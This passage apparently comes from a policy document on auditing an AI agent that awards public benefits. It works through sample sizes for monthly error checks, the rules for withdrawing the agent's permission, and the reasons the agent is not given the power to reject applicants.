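The monthly sample has a fixed size because a percentage can leave too few cases. The agent will make about 333 awards a month, so a 10% sample, like the one in Utah's last stage, would contain 33. If a fault raised the serious error rate to 2%, a sample of 33 would include a serious error in only about half of months. A sample of 100 would include at least one in 87% of months, and two or more, enough to withdraw the permission, in about 60%. Even a good agent, with a true error rate of 0.3%, would have two or more errors in the sample in about one month out of 27, and the office would then spend some weeks approving awards by hand.

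Caseworkers also reject people wrongly, perhaps more often than one time in 1,000, so the office could be accused of inconsistency. If it found that its caseworkers made more wrongful rejections than the agent, the case for refusing the agent that power would be weaker. It would still matter that an applicant can explain her situation to a caseworker before the decision, and that a wrongful rejection may be harder to undo than a wrong award.

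The agent would have to propose 2,995 rejections without a wrongful one to show that it meets the 0.1% limit. At 600 proposals every four months, that would take about 20 months, and the office will probably have changed the model before then.
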